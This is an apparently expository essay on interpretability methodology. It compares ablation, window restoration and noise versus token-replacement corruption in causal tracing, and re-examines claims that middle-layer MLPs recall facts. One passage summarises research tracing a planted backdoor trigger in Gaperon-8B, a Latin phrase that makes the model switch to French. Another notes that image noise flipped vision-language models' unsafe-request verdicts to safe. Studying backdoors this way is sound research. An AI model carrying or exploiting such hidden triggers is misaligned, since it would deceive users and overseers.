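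One way to separate the causes is to vary what replaces the missing output. For the first MLP, each cause taken alone predicts the following:

| Replacement | Task work that uses context | Preparation | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | damage | damage | damage |
| The output for a different token | damage | damage | little damage |
| The output for the same token, computed without context | damage | little damage | little damage |

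Replacing with zero, as Lad and colleagues did, gives no way to distinguish the causes. They chose zero over an average so that they could compare deletions with swaps.

Even so, the size of the damage from deleting the first layer suggests that at least part of it is disruption rather than lost information. A model that ignored its input and predicted every word from its overall frequency should have a perplexity well below 10,000, because a few common words make up much of any text. Losing information alone probably wouldn't make a model do worse than that.

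Retraining is another test because it lets later layers adapt to unfamiliar inputs. *No Free Swap* reports that 200 steps of fine-tuning reversed 48–60% of the increase in perplexity caused by removing layers from Qwen3-8B, after accounting for the benefit of training on similar text. This suggests that roughly half of the damage came from disrupting later layers, although fine-tuning can also relearn some of what the missing layers did. The figure does not carry over to the first layer, where the damage is much larger.

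Removing components that do task-specific work should also hurt some tasks far more than others. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives an example from Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components. Removing all the attention in the middle third of the network reduced the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 0.568 to 0.441. Removing the state-space components there reduced it almost as much, to 0.454. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 0.000 without the attention and 0.280 without the state-space components. Since the two removals did about equal general damage, the difference on GSM8K suggests that arithmetic needs something from attention in those layers.

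The zero would be weak evidence by itself, since *Llama SLayer 8B* also reports a GSM8K score of zero after layers were deleted or inserted. Ablations of early layers rarely allow such a comparison. Removing the state-space components in the first third of Falcon-H1 lowered its MMLU score to 0.255, about what guessing among four options would give, and selective damage can't be detected in a model that is already guessing.

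### Early layers that do task work

A smaller ablation can avoid this problem. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a search for the weights that GPT-2 uses to represent whether a noun is singular or plural. Ablating those weights in early MLPs destroyed the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, whereas ablating equally many random weights did little. In GPT-2 small, the largest drop came from the ablation in the first MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, the first two MLPs mattered most, but the result for the second is clearer because random ablations did less harm there. General disruption cannot easily explain the difference between chosen and random weights. However, many other tasks could also use a noun's number, so computing it is both work on this task and preparation for others.

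Joining the pieces of a word requires information from more than one token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports patching experiments on two-token words, with one run in which the model puts the word together and one in which it fails. In 6,254 pairs, the two words had the same first token. Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP at the second token closed 53% of the gap between the runs, while patching that layer's attention output closed 1%. The paper concludes that the MLP combines the local token with information that attention has brought from the first token.

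The 53% is not strong evidence for this, because the inputs differ at the second token and the clean MLP output may just restore that token's identity. The pairs with the same last token are better evidence. In those pairs, most of the effect came from patching the layer 1 attention output at the second position. The token there is the same in both runs, so the patch must carry information about the first token.

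Detecting a repeated name is the clearest example of work that early layers do for a task. To answer "John", GPT-2 small has to detect that "Mary" has already occurred. Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that attend from the second "Mary" to the first: heads 1 and 10 in layer 0 and head 0 in layer 3. They also gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Head 1 in layer 0 and the layer 3 head were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of each token, but head 10 was not. On ordinary text, head 10 mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to the earlier copy when a name repeats.

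In the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified for the task, removing all three heads left a score of 0.60. Putting back only head 1 raised it to 1.90, only head 10 to 1.66, and only the layer 3 head to 1.05. Heads 1 and 10 are in the first layer, but they are not restoring a lost embedding. Whether a name is a repeat depends on the rest of the sentence, so it can't be looked up from the token alone.

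## How restoring several layers at once exaggerates a peak

The first MLP is unusual in having a large effect by itself. Restoring a single output generally had little effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time, a procedure called window restoration. For the value plotted at layer l, they copied the clean MLP outputs of layers l − 4 to l + 5 into the corrupted run at one token position and let the model recompute the rest. They did the same for attention outputs. GPT-2 XL's layers are numbered 0 to 47, and they shortened any window that would have run past either end.

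The MLP peak in their averaged heat map comes from such a window. The gain is highest around layer 17 at the last subject token, where restoring MLPs 13 to 22 together recovers 6.6 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise removed, a recovery of 0.35. The plot doesn't show whether layer 17 contributes more or less than the other nine layers. Zhang and Nanda therefore read the result as a claim about a window of layers.

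A wider window also comes closer to undoing the corruption, because it replaces more of the corrupted outputs with values the model computed from the intact name.

### One strong layer becomes a broad band

Suppose first that the effects of separate layers simply add up. Writing e(k) for the effect of restoring MLP k alone, the value plotted at layer l is

W(l) = e(l−4) + e(l−3) + … + e(l+5)

A single strong layer in the middle of the network lies in ten windows, so it appears as a plateau ten layers wide. A block of n strong layers appears as a bright region n + 9 layers wide. The width of a bright region is therefore a poor measure of how many layers are involved unless it is corrected for the width of the window.

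With ten-layer windows, the first MLP lies in every window centred on layers 0 to 4. With five-layer windows, which run from l − 2 to l + 2, it lies in those centred on layers 0 to 2. Windows near either end of the network also contain fewer layers. A ten-layer window centred on layer 0 contains only six MLPs, and the number rises to ten at layer 4. In GPT-2 XL, the window centred on layer 47 contains only five.

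Now suppose that restoring the first MLP alone gives a recovery of 0.50 and restoring any other MLP gives 0.02:

| Plotted layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Window of five | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Window of ten | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ten-layer plot has a broad early band that is brightest at layer 4 and ends abruptly after it, even though layer 4's own MLP does almost nothing. The band brightens toward layer 4 only because the window includes a growing number of weak layers, but a reader could easily mistake this for a process that builds up over five layers.

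The drop at the end of the band is misleading too. Under the additive assumption,

W(l+1) − W(l) = e(l+6) − e(l−4)

so the fall between plotted layers 4 and 5 equals the effect of MLP 10 minus that of MLP 0. It measures nothing about layers 4 and 5 themselves.

As the window narrows, the brightest point moves from layer 4 to layer 2 and finally to layer 0, which shows that the strong layer is the first one. If the last layer were the strong one, the brightest point would move toward the top instead. This arithmetic predicts the shift toward both ends that Hase and colleagues saw in GPT-J. A process that really occupied the first five layers would still look five layers wide when restored one layer at a time, provided each layer had a visible effect by itself.

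The same ten-layer window also blurs the results more in models with fewer layers. It covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, but it would cover more than a third of the 28-layer GPT-J and ten of the twelve layers in GPT-2 small.

### Why a window can beat the sum of its layers

In practice, restoring several layers together often recovers more than the sum of what they recover separately, whereas the discussion so far has treated the window as only spreading effects out and adding them. Zhang and Nanda offer two reasons for the larger joint effect, both as speculation.

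One reason that restoring several layers at once exaggerates a peak is that the window blocks corrupted information. When a researcher restores a single MLP output, the next MLP still reads a state that contains the noise, and its output may counteract the repair. For example, two neighbouring MLPs might each add 1 to the score of the right answer if their input is clean and 0 if it is corrupt. When its input is corrupt, the second might also remove half of whatever the first added, because that addition does not fit the noisy state around it. Restoring the first MLP alone then gains 0.5, and restoring the second alone gains 1. Restoring both gains 2, a third more than the sum, because the second MLP's clean output replaces the output that would have removed half of the first's contribution.

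The other reason is that the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a large boost to the right word's logit. This could happen if a later component responds only when the outputs of several MLPs are all present, like the AND gate described earlier. Restoring any one layer then has no effect, so the single-layer effects sum to zero, while restoring the whole window can recover the answer completely. In this case the window's peak reflects a real effect that doesn't appear in the single-layer plot.

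In a linear network, though, the sum of the single-layer effects is too large a baseline whenever layers build on one another. Say the embedding holds 1 unit of information in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and each of two MLPs adds half of the current state. The clean state grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Restoring only the first MLP's output gives a final state of 0.75, of which 0.25 comes from the second MLP's response to it. Restoring only the second MLP's output also gives 0.75. Restoring both gives 1.25, less than the sum of 1.5, because the sum counts the 0.25 that passes through both MLPs twice. When layers reinforce each other in this way, the effect of restoring a window of layers can exceed the sum only if something else more than offsets the double counting.

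### The probability curve exaggerates peaks without any interaction

A third cause of inflation lies in the score itself. Many studies measure the probability of the right answer, which does not rise in proportion to the evidence for it. Let the logit x here mean the answer's log-odds, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. Then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

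The curve is nearly flat at very low logits and steepest at x = 0, where the probability is one half.

Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a logit of −4, or a probability of 0.018, and restoring any one of five layers adds exactly 1 to the logit, regardless of the other four. Restoring one layer raises the logit to −3 and the probability by 0.029, so the five separate gains in probability sum to 0.147. Restoring all five layers together raises the logit to +1 and the probability by 0.713, which is nearly five times that sum, even though the layers do not interact and their effects on the logit simply add.

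The curve also makes a strong site stand out more against a weaker one. Compare these five layers with another five that each add half a logit from the same starting point:

| Each layer adds | Gain from one layer | Sum of five | Gain from all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 0.029 | 0.147 | 0.713 |
| 0.5 logit | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.164 |

The first site is twice as strong as the second. Single-layer probabilities make it look 2.6 times as strong, and restoring a window of layers makes it look 4.3 times as strong. A gentle rise in the middle of the network can therefore look like a prominent peak. Dividing by the total effect to get recovery does not correct this, because it rescales the whole plot and leaves these ratios unchanged.

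Restoring several layers together can also raise the answer's probability by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the corrupted run leaves the answer at a logit of 0 and each of five layers adds 1 to it, restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.231, while restoring all five raises it by 0.493, less than half the sum of the five separate increases. How much a window inflates a peak therefore depends on how strongly the corruption has suppressed the answer.

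Averages from GPT-2 XL give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. With the noise, the right word has an average probability of 8.47%, and restoring the best MLP window raises it to 15.0%. If a single prompt had these values and ten MLPs contributed equal amounts of log-odds, restoring each MLP alone would add about 0.51 percentage points. Those gains would sum to 5.1 points, while restoring all ten together would add 6.5, about 1.27 times as much. Real prompts differ widely from the average, so the curve's true contribution could be larger or smaller.

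The same conversion shows roughly how much the curve affects a comparison between components. At the last subject token, Meng and colleagues report a peak of 6.6 points for windows of MLPs and 1.6 for windows of attention outputs, a ratio of 4.1. In log-odds, starting again from 8.47%, the ratio is about 3.4, so the curve accounts for only a modest part of this contrast.

### Joint windows against summed single layers

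Zhang and Nanda measured the inflation directly. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL gives the right word an average probability of 49.0%, and corrupted the subjects with Gaussian noise. They then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, either for a whole window of layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, or for each layer separately, adding up the effects over the same window. Both methods cover the same layers and blur the results across them in the same way, so the difference between them reflects only what joint restoration adds.

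In the middle layers, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak with three-layer windows, 1.75 times with five-layer windows and 1.59 times with ten-layer windows. Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison with token replacement and with logit differences, and report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak across these combinations.

A logit difference does not pass through the probability curve, so the curve cannot explain an excess in logit differences. Blocking, joint computation or some other nonlinearity in the network must contribute. The experiment does not separate these causes, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it does.

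Oddly, the factor is smaller for ten layers than for five. Double counting in the sum may be part of the reason, since five layers contain 10 pairs in which an earlier layer can feed a later one, and ten layers contain 45. The probability curve also flattens as the answer approaches certainty, which could limit the joint gain on prompts that recover well. Both explanations are guesses, and comparing the complete curves in log-odds would help test them.

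A window plot can differ from a plot of single layers by much more than the factor of 1.59, because that factor compares the joint effect with a sum of ten effects. If ten neighbouring MLPs had equal effects, the summed peak would be ten times as high as any one of them, and the joint peak about sixteen times. With single layers, Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak near layer 15, and their further plots show no strong middle-layer peak under either metric or either kind of corruption. Deciding whether the factual-recall peak is real therefore requires evidence other than its height in a window plot.

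### When a window is the right tool

The case for restoring a window of layers is that restoring single layers can miss computation that many layers share. Meng and colleagues took the negligible effects of single outputs as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers. If they are right, restoring one layer at a time would make the whole group look unimportant. For individual prompts, they could usually find a window of ten consecutive MLPs that nearly restored the answer. With the best window chosen for each prompt, the answer's average probability reached 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean run, a recovery of about 0.82. This selection inflates the recovery, but a value this high would be hard to get if MLP outputs carried no useful information.

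The same pattern would also appear if ten MLPs each passed on a little of the corrupted name, with tiny separate effects and a large joint one. Restoring a window of layers can show that their outputs are together sufficient for much of the repair. It cannot distinguish layers that accumulate a fact from layers that repeatedly supply the subject, or show which of the ten matters most.

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small. This seems reasonable, although that is also when there is least to check a window plot against. The curve of summed single-layer effects is especially useful then. If it has the same peak at a lower height, the window has mainly amplified an existing pattern. If it is flat, the peak depends on an interaction between layers or on the probability curve, and logit differences can help to tell which.

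### Windows in recent studies

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* still restores a window of consecutive layers when it traces MLP or attention outputs because, as in Meng and colleagues' work, restoring a single layer has little effect. It pairs the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with the left-to-right models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, and finds weaker and more diffuse peaks in the diffusion models. Since peaks tend to be sharper for facts that a model knows confidently, the study also compares each pair on groups of facts with similar clean probabilities, and the difference remains in every group.

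That comparison rules out one explanation but does not control for the corrupted probability. Two models can both give an answer 60% probability in the clean run, then fall to 1% and 20% under noise. The same gain in log-odds would then raise their probabilities by different amounts, producing peaks of different heights. The weaker peaks may still reflect more spread-out recall, as the study proposes, but a comparison in log-odds would be better evidence. The editing results do not depend on this question, because the study chose which layers to edit by measuring how well edits worked there.

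A window of whole residual states behaves differently from a window of MLP outputs. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They changed one feature of a chart or question, such as the bar's height or the colours in the legend, and restored the states at the affected positions. They repeated the analysis with windows of two and four layers, reasoning that single-layer patches could underestimate how long distributed information remains accessible.

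The effects of restoring whole states do not add up as those of restoring MLP outputs do, because each later state already contains the earlier ones. In the three-layer toy network from before, restoring a window of whole states recovers exactly as much as restoring the best single state in it. Restoring the corrupted token recovers 0.9 after layer 1 and 0.3 after layer 2. Restoring it after both layers still recovers 0.9, because the readout position already reads clean information from layer 2 onward when the token is restored after layer 1 alone. At the readout position, the same two restorations recover 0.1 and 0.7 separately, and 0.7 together.

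The window still makes the handover look more gradual or appear at a different layer. The layer with the highest recovery is the first in the window for the corrupted token and the last for the readout position. Both positions therefore look important at once. Their recoveries of 0.9 and 0.7 add up to 1.6, although single-layer recoveries in this network always add up to 1. If a researcher plots the result at the middle of a longer window, the corrupted token appears to matter until a later layer than it does, and the readout position appears to matter from an earlier layer than it does.

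Niu and colleagues found higher recovery when they patched windows of layers, and attributed it to the larger number of replaced states. Patches for a changed legend or series name still lost their effect at earlier layers than patches for bar height or axis scale. This order is better evidence than the heights of the curves, because windows of equal width shift all these curves in much the same way.

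Windows can also extend over token positions, which raises a similar problem. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave medical vision-language models a correct image with a misleading sentence. At each layer, they replaced the hidden states near the answer with states from a run without the contradiction, and measured how far the model's preference moved back. They tried windows of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens and the whole sequence. To choose among them, they rescaled each layer curve to run from 0 to 1 and measured how closely it agreed with the median curve. The eight-token curve agreed best in all six models, with scores of 0.995 to 0.999, while the whole-sequence curve scored between 0.70 and 0.86.

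The test shows that the layer profile depends on the size of the window, but it is weak evidence that eight is the right size. The median leaves out the whole-sequence curve, and eight is the middle of the five remaining sizes. If the curve changes steadily as the window grows, the median equals the eight-token curve at every layer, so the score will be near 1 regardless of where the model handles the conflict.

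Zhu and colleagues attribute the smoother curves from very wide windows to over-patching, and the limiting case supports this explanation. If the two prompts had the same length, replacing every state at a layer with its clean value would make the rest of the computation match the clean run. The repair would be complete whichever layer was patched, so the curve would be flat.

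## How the type of corruption changes the early-layer picture

How strong an early layer's effect appears also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. Gaussian noising turns "the Eiffel Tower" into vectors that don't match any word. Token replacement substitutes another name, such as "the Colosseum", so the model answers a different but ordinary question.

With either method, recovery at the embedding layer is guaranteed to be 1. The methods differ in the layers above because noise can also disrupt parts of the network unrelated to the fact in question.

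### What noise does to an embedding

The usual noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Suppose that the coordinates of an embedding average zero with standard deviation σ, and that the noise adds an independent value with standard deviation kσ to each. With many coordinates, the noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so

length of the noised embedding ÷ length of the original ≈ √(1 + k²)

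cosine between the two ≈ 1 ÷ √(1 + k²)

For k = 3, the noised embedding is 3.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it. The first layer's normalisation step shrinks the vector to a standard length, which leaves the original token's embedding at about a third of its usual strength.

In this idealised picture, the original token could still be identified by comparing the noised vector with the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, so an unrelated token would typically have a cosine of only about 0.025 with the noised vector. The network does worse than this comparison because it was never trained to process such vectors. Replacing the token removes its identity completely but leaves an input that the network can process normally.

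Noise probably disrupts the first layers most because they read the embeddings directly, when the residual stream contains little else. Restoring an early component can therefore repair general disruption to the model's processing as well as recover the missing fact.

Suppose noise lowers the right answer's score by 4 points, 2 because information about the fact is lost and 2 because noise stops a later head from locating the names in the sentence. Restoring an early component that only helps this head might bring back 1 point, a recovery of 0.25. Under replacement, the later head works in both runs and the early component has the same output in both, so restoring the component changes nothing. The component appears important only under noise, although it carries no information about the fact. Noise can also hide a component that does carry the fact, because restoring it may have no effect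 if noise has broken the head that reads it.

### Evidence from the name task

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on the task in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives something to John. They corrupted the second "Mary" either by adding noise or by changing it to "John", which makes "Mary" the right answer. They then restored one attention head at a time on 500 prompts, and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

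Head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) is one of the heads that help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. However, when the input was corrupted with noise, restoring the head's clean output made the right name less likely. The effect was large enough to count the head as harmful on two of three measures, and the third, the logit difference, showed a weaker effect in the same direction. When the input was corrupted by replacement, none of the measures showed harm.

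Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise breaks this head because the head reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "Mary" does largely disappear in the corrupted run. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the patch replaces the head's broken output with its clean one. Later components must also respond badly to a correct signal when the rest of the state is noisy.

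In later layers, a few heads copy the answer from the sentence to the last token. In clean runs they gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacement produced the same pattern with the two names swapped, but under noise the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. The nearly even split is weak evidence, because a working head would also divide its attention if it received no information about which name was repeated. The drop in total attention to the two names, from at least 0.58 to 0.47, is more suggestive of disruption.

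A second experiment addresses this objection. Another group of heads steers the copying heads away from the repeated name, so restoring the steering heads supplies the missing information. The logit difference recovery was 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise. The copying heads' attention also returned nearly to normal under replacement but not under noise. The noise evidently disrupted something besides the identity of the repeated name.

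In other tasks, noise can add early heads to the results or remove them. When GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, noise picked out a first-layer head by logit difference, while replacing "45" with "01" picked out nothing below layer 6. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, replacement picked out three first-layer heads at the corrupted word. Noise picked out only one of them at that word, plus two early heads at other positions. Discounting the early layers of a noise-based heat map is therefore not enough to correct it.

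### What replacement leaves out

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they call their evidence against noise tentative and say they do not claim that results from noise are "illusory or overly inflated". Noise gave a higher middle-layer peak than replacement for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave a concentration up to four times as sharp when they restored single MLPs at the last token. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

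The choice of score can further exaggerate the peaks from replacement. One score that Zhang and Nanda tested divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. A gain of 0.01 counts as 0.1 if the corrupted probability is 0.1, but as 10 if it is 0.001. Replacement usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, so its peaks on this score are extremely tall.

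Replacement can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, the right name had an average probability of 0.48 in clean runs, 0.13 under noise and 0.03 under replacement. A patch could therefore lower the probability under replacement by at most 0.03 on average, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as harmful. Head 11.10 does work against the right name, but it lowered the probability by only 0.022 and was not counted. The logit difference has no such lower limit and did reveal the head.

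A more basic limit is that replacement traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country, because those components do the same thing in both prompts.

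This may explain why replacement missed head 0 in layer 3, one of the heads that detect the repeated name. Changing the second "Mary" to "John" still leaves a repeated name in the sentence. Noise removes the repetition, and it did identify this head on two of the three measures. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing one name to a third, so that no name occurs twice, as another way to test for components that detect repetition. That change would also be a useful control for the attention figures, since it removes the same information as noise while keeping real words.

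### Which token to corrupt

Changing a different word in the same sentence can bring out a different group of heads. Zhang and Nanda repeated the name experiment with the second "Mary" intact and the first two names replaced by unrelated ones. With replacement and logit differences, the results were:

| Corrupted tokens | Helpful heads found |
|---|---|
| The second "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
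| The first "John" and "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

The first row includes three of the four steering heads but only one of the three heads that copy the name. The second row has all three copying heads and no steering heads. This makes sense because "John" no longer appears in the second corrupted prompt. Restoring a steering head cannot bring the name back, whereas a copying head's clean output already contains it.

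The earliest helpful head is in layer 5 or layer 9 depending on which word the researcher changes, even though the model, the clean prompt and the score stay the same. A researcher could therefore reasonably conclude from a heat map for this task either that early layers matter or that they don't. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several corruptions.

### How strong the noise should be

Noise that is too weak leaves the answer intact, and there is then nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen even slightly below the usual strength. They credit the finding to Zhang and Nanda, whose paper reports no tests of other noise levels. The formulas for the noised embedding show how quickly the original token fades:

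| Noise ÷ embedding standard deviation | Length relative to the original | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

Stronger noise hides the token better but also gives the network a more unusual input, so no noise level removes only the fact. Meng and colleagues describe their tracing as robust under different noise configurations. That rules out a lucky choice of noise as the explanation for their results, but it cannot show whether replacing the token with a real word would have produced the same heat map.

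Researchers still use the factor of three, for example in *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads language models. But noise scaled by this factor can do very different amounts of damage in different models. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues added such noise to all the image tokens in three vision-language models that had correctly judged a request to be unsafe. The noise changed the verdict to safe in only 16 of 84 runs with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 21 of 45 with InternVL3-8B and 25 of 69 with Gemma-3-12B.

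### Comparing corruptions layer by layer

The clearest contrast between early and late layers comes from Gaperon-8B, a language model with a planted trigger that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) corrupted the phrase with either noise or common English words such as "the", then restored the clean state at its last token, which is also the readout position. For the noise, they replaced the embeddings with random vectors of ordinary size, whereas the usual method adds larger noise to the embeddings.

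Recovery with noise and with English words agreed to within about three percentage points after layers 7, 15 and 31. After layer 3, it was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which combine the trigger's tokens and receive meaningless input from the noised positions. English words cannot supply the missing trigger either, so the 47% must come from information the last token already contained after layer 3. Noise in the other positions apparently stops the network from using that information.

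Some of the difference in recovery arises because the two corrupted runs start from different scores. The median score for French over English was 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with English words. A 1% recovery under noise means a restored score of about −0.8. With English words, the same score would be a recovery of about 20%, because that run starts lower. The network's response to noise would account for the remaining difference, roughly 27 of the 46 percentage points.

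The paper's discussion of related work describes noise as inflating early-layer recovery, but its measurements show the reverse. Those measurements do support the paper's broader concern about noise, which produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases.

Researchers can corrupt an image without noise by changing one meaningful element. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) paired pictures such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass, and restored MLP outputs at the text tokens of the vision-language model BLIP. The early and middle MLPs stood out with these pairs, but only the last layer did with noise. They prefer the pairs partly because other studies also emphasize middle layers, but that reasoning is circular if the role of those layers is in question. Their stronger evidence is that they got similar heat maps when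 an image generator repainted one element of each picture. *V-SEAM* (2025) also edits objects, attributes or relations in an image before patching.

Different ways of degrading an image can also give different results. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, compared blur with noise from a diffusion process in six vision-language models. The highest recovery from a single image token averaged 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur in Qwen-2.5, but 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur in LLaVA-1.5. The standard deviations across repeated runs with noise were almost 0.4, so a single run could easily have reversed either comparison.

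Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found much closer agreement about where information moves. Besides adding noise, they used pairs of images that differ only in a small edited region, such as a traffic light that turns red. They located the handover by the first layer at which restoring the final token recovers more than half of the verdict. They also restored the edited region in the layers before the handover and averaged the recovery:

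| Model | Handover, noise | Handover, edited image | Early recovery, noise | Early recovery, edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 44 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Changing the type of corruption moves the handover by at most two layers, in networks of 28 to 64 layers. Early recovery changes more. Noise lowers it in Qwen but raises it in Gemma. The noise figures come only from runs in which noise changed the verdict, and in Qwen those runs involve 9 of the 28 image pairs.

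## The claim that facts are recalled in middle layers, re-examined

The best-known conclusion drawn from causal tracing is Meng and colleagues' proposal that GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject such as "Space Needle" in two steps. First, MLPs in the middle layers add memorised information about the subject to the residual stream at its last token. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The component (MLPs), the depth (middle layers) and the position (the last subject token) are separate parts of the claim, and any one could be wrong while the others are right.

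### The trace

The main evidence is the average trace of 1,000 facts. At the last subject token, restoring a window of MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the peak around layer 17, while restoring a window of attention outputs raised it by at most 1.6 points. Attention matters more at the last word of the prompt, where the best window, centred on layer 32, raised the probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

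The attention effect at the last word is unsurprising. The MLP effect at the name is more informative because the architecture doesn't require MLPs there to contribute to the answer. Confidence intervals show that the peak is not due to chance in sampling the prompts, but they don't rule out an artifact of the method, which would be just as consistent across prompts.

Meng and colleagues also found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although the peak layer varied. They used the same kind of noise throughout, so these models would share any artifact caused by the noise. The early attention effect at that token in GPT-J also appears in GPT-NeoX. The paper suggests that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that networks with fewer layers have to collect the name within a layer or two.

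### Freezing the MLPs

In their paper, Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs without using windows. They restored a single clean state at the last subject token, but held every later MLP at that token to its output from the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as it had with the MLPs running normally.

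The harm done by freezing the later MLPs is evidence against the first MLP as the explanation. The clean state after the first layer already contains the first MLP's clean output, so if that output were enough, freezing the later MLPs would do little harm.

Part of the result is guaranteed, however. Suppose that ten MLPs at the subject token supply the whole answer, each contributing its share only if its input is clean. Without freezing, restoring the state at any layer gives a recovery of 1. With the later MLPs frozen, recovery is the total share of the MLPs whose outputs the restored state already contains:

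| Restored after MLP number | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten contribute equally | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Only MLPs 4, 5 and 6 contribute | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Recovery at the top must match the unfrozen experiment because there is nothing left to freeze. The loss in the lowest layers suggests that MLPs matter, but it looks the same in both rows. Only the layers where the frozen curve catches up with the unfrozen one can show that the middle of the network is special. Meng and colleagues place this change at about layer 18, which agrees with the peak at layer 17.

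The model computed the frozen MLP outputs from a noisy name, so dozens of them could outweigh the effect of a clean state even if the MLPs normally added little about the fact. Freezing each MLP at its average output over ordinary text would help to separate these explanations.

The paper contrasts this result with a second experiment that froze attention instead and found no such change. The contrast is weaker than it looks because attention at the last token of a long name reads the name's earlier tokens, which remain noisy whether or not attention is frozen. Freezing attention therefore mostly replaces corrupted outputs with similar corrupted outputs, and should make little difference even if attention is important in a clean run.

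Neither version shows whether the MLPs at the name retrieve the fact or only prepare the name for later use. The researchers froze MLPs only at the subject token, so those at the end of the prompt still ran normally. Attention could carry a well-processed version of "Space Needle" to the last word, where MLPs could turn it into "Seattle", and the freezing results would look much the same.

### The first MLP, the window and the noise

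The window behind the peak covers layers 13 to 22. It does not include the first MLP, which therefore cannot account for the peak.

Restoring a window of layers together accounts for more of the peak's height. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, they found only a weak peak near layer 15, and the effect of joint restoration exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects by more than half. This is consistent with the original claim that many middle layers each add a little, but it makes the peak's height poor evidence for that claim. The single-state result at layer 15 is also inconclusive, because the peak could mark the point where the last token of the name has finished collecting information from the earlier ones.

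The type of corruption also matters. On their paired factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject and restored five MLPs at a time. When they replaced the subject with another real one, the peak hardly stood out, whether they scored the answer by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

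Some of the gap in probability may come from different starting points, since the same gain in log-odds adds less to a probability of 1% than to one of 8%. But the peak also shrinks when measured in logit differences, so starting points cannot explain the whole gap.

Adding noise to the subject may inflate the middle-layer peak by disrupting unrelated parts of the network, while replacing the subject with another may hide processing common to both, such as marking each as a landmark. But replacement is the more relevant test of a claim about recalling particular facts because it isolates what differs between two facts, and it produces only a small peak.

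Meng and colleagues tried gentler noise, drawn to match the mean and covariance of real token embeddings. It damaged the answers enough for tracing to work, but the effects were smaller than with the usual noise. Even this noise does not turn one name into another, so it cannot substitute for replacing the name.

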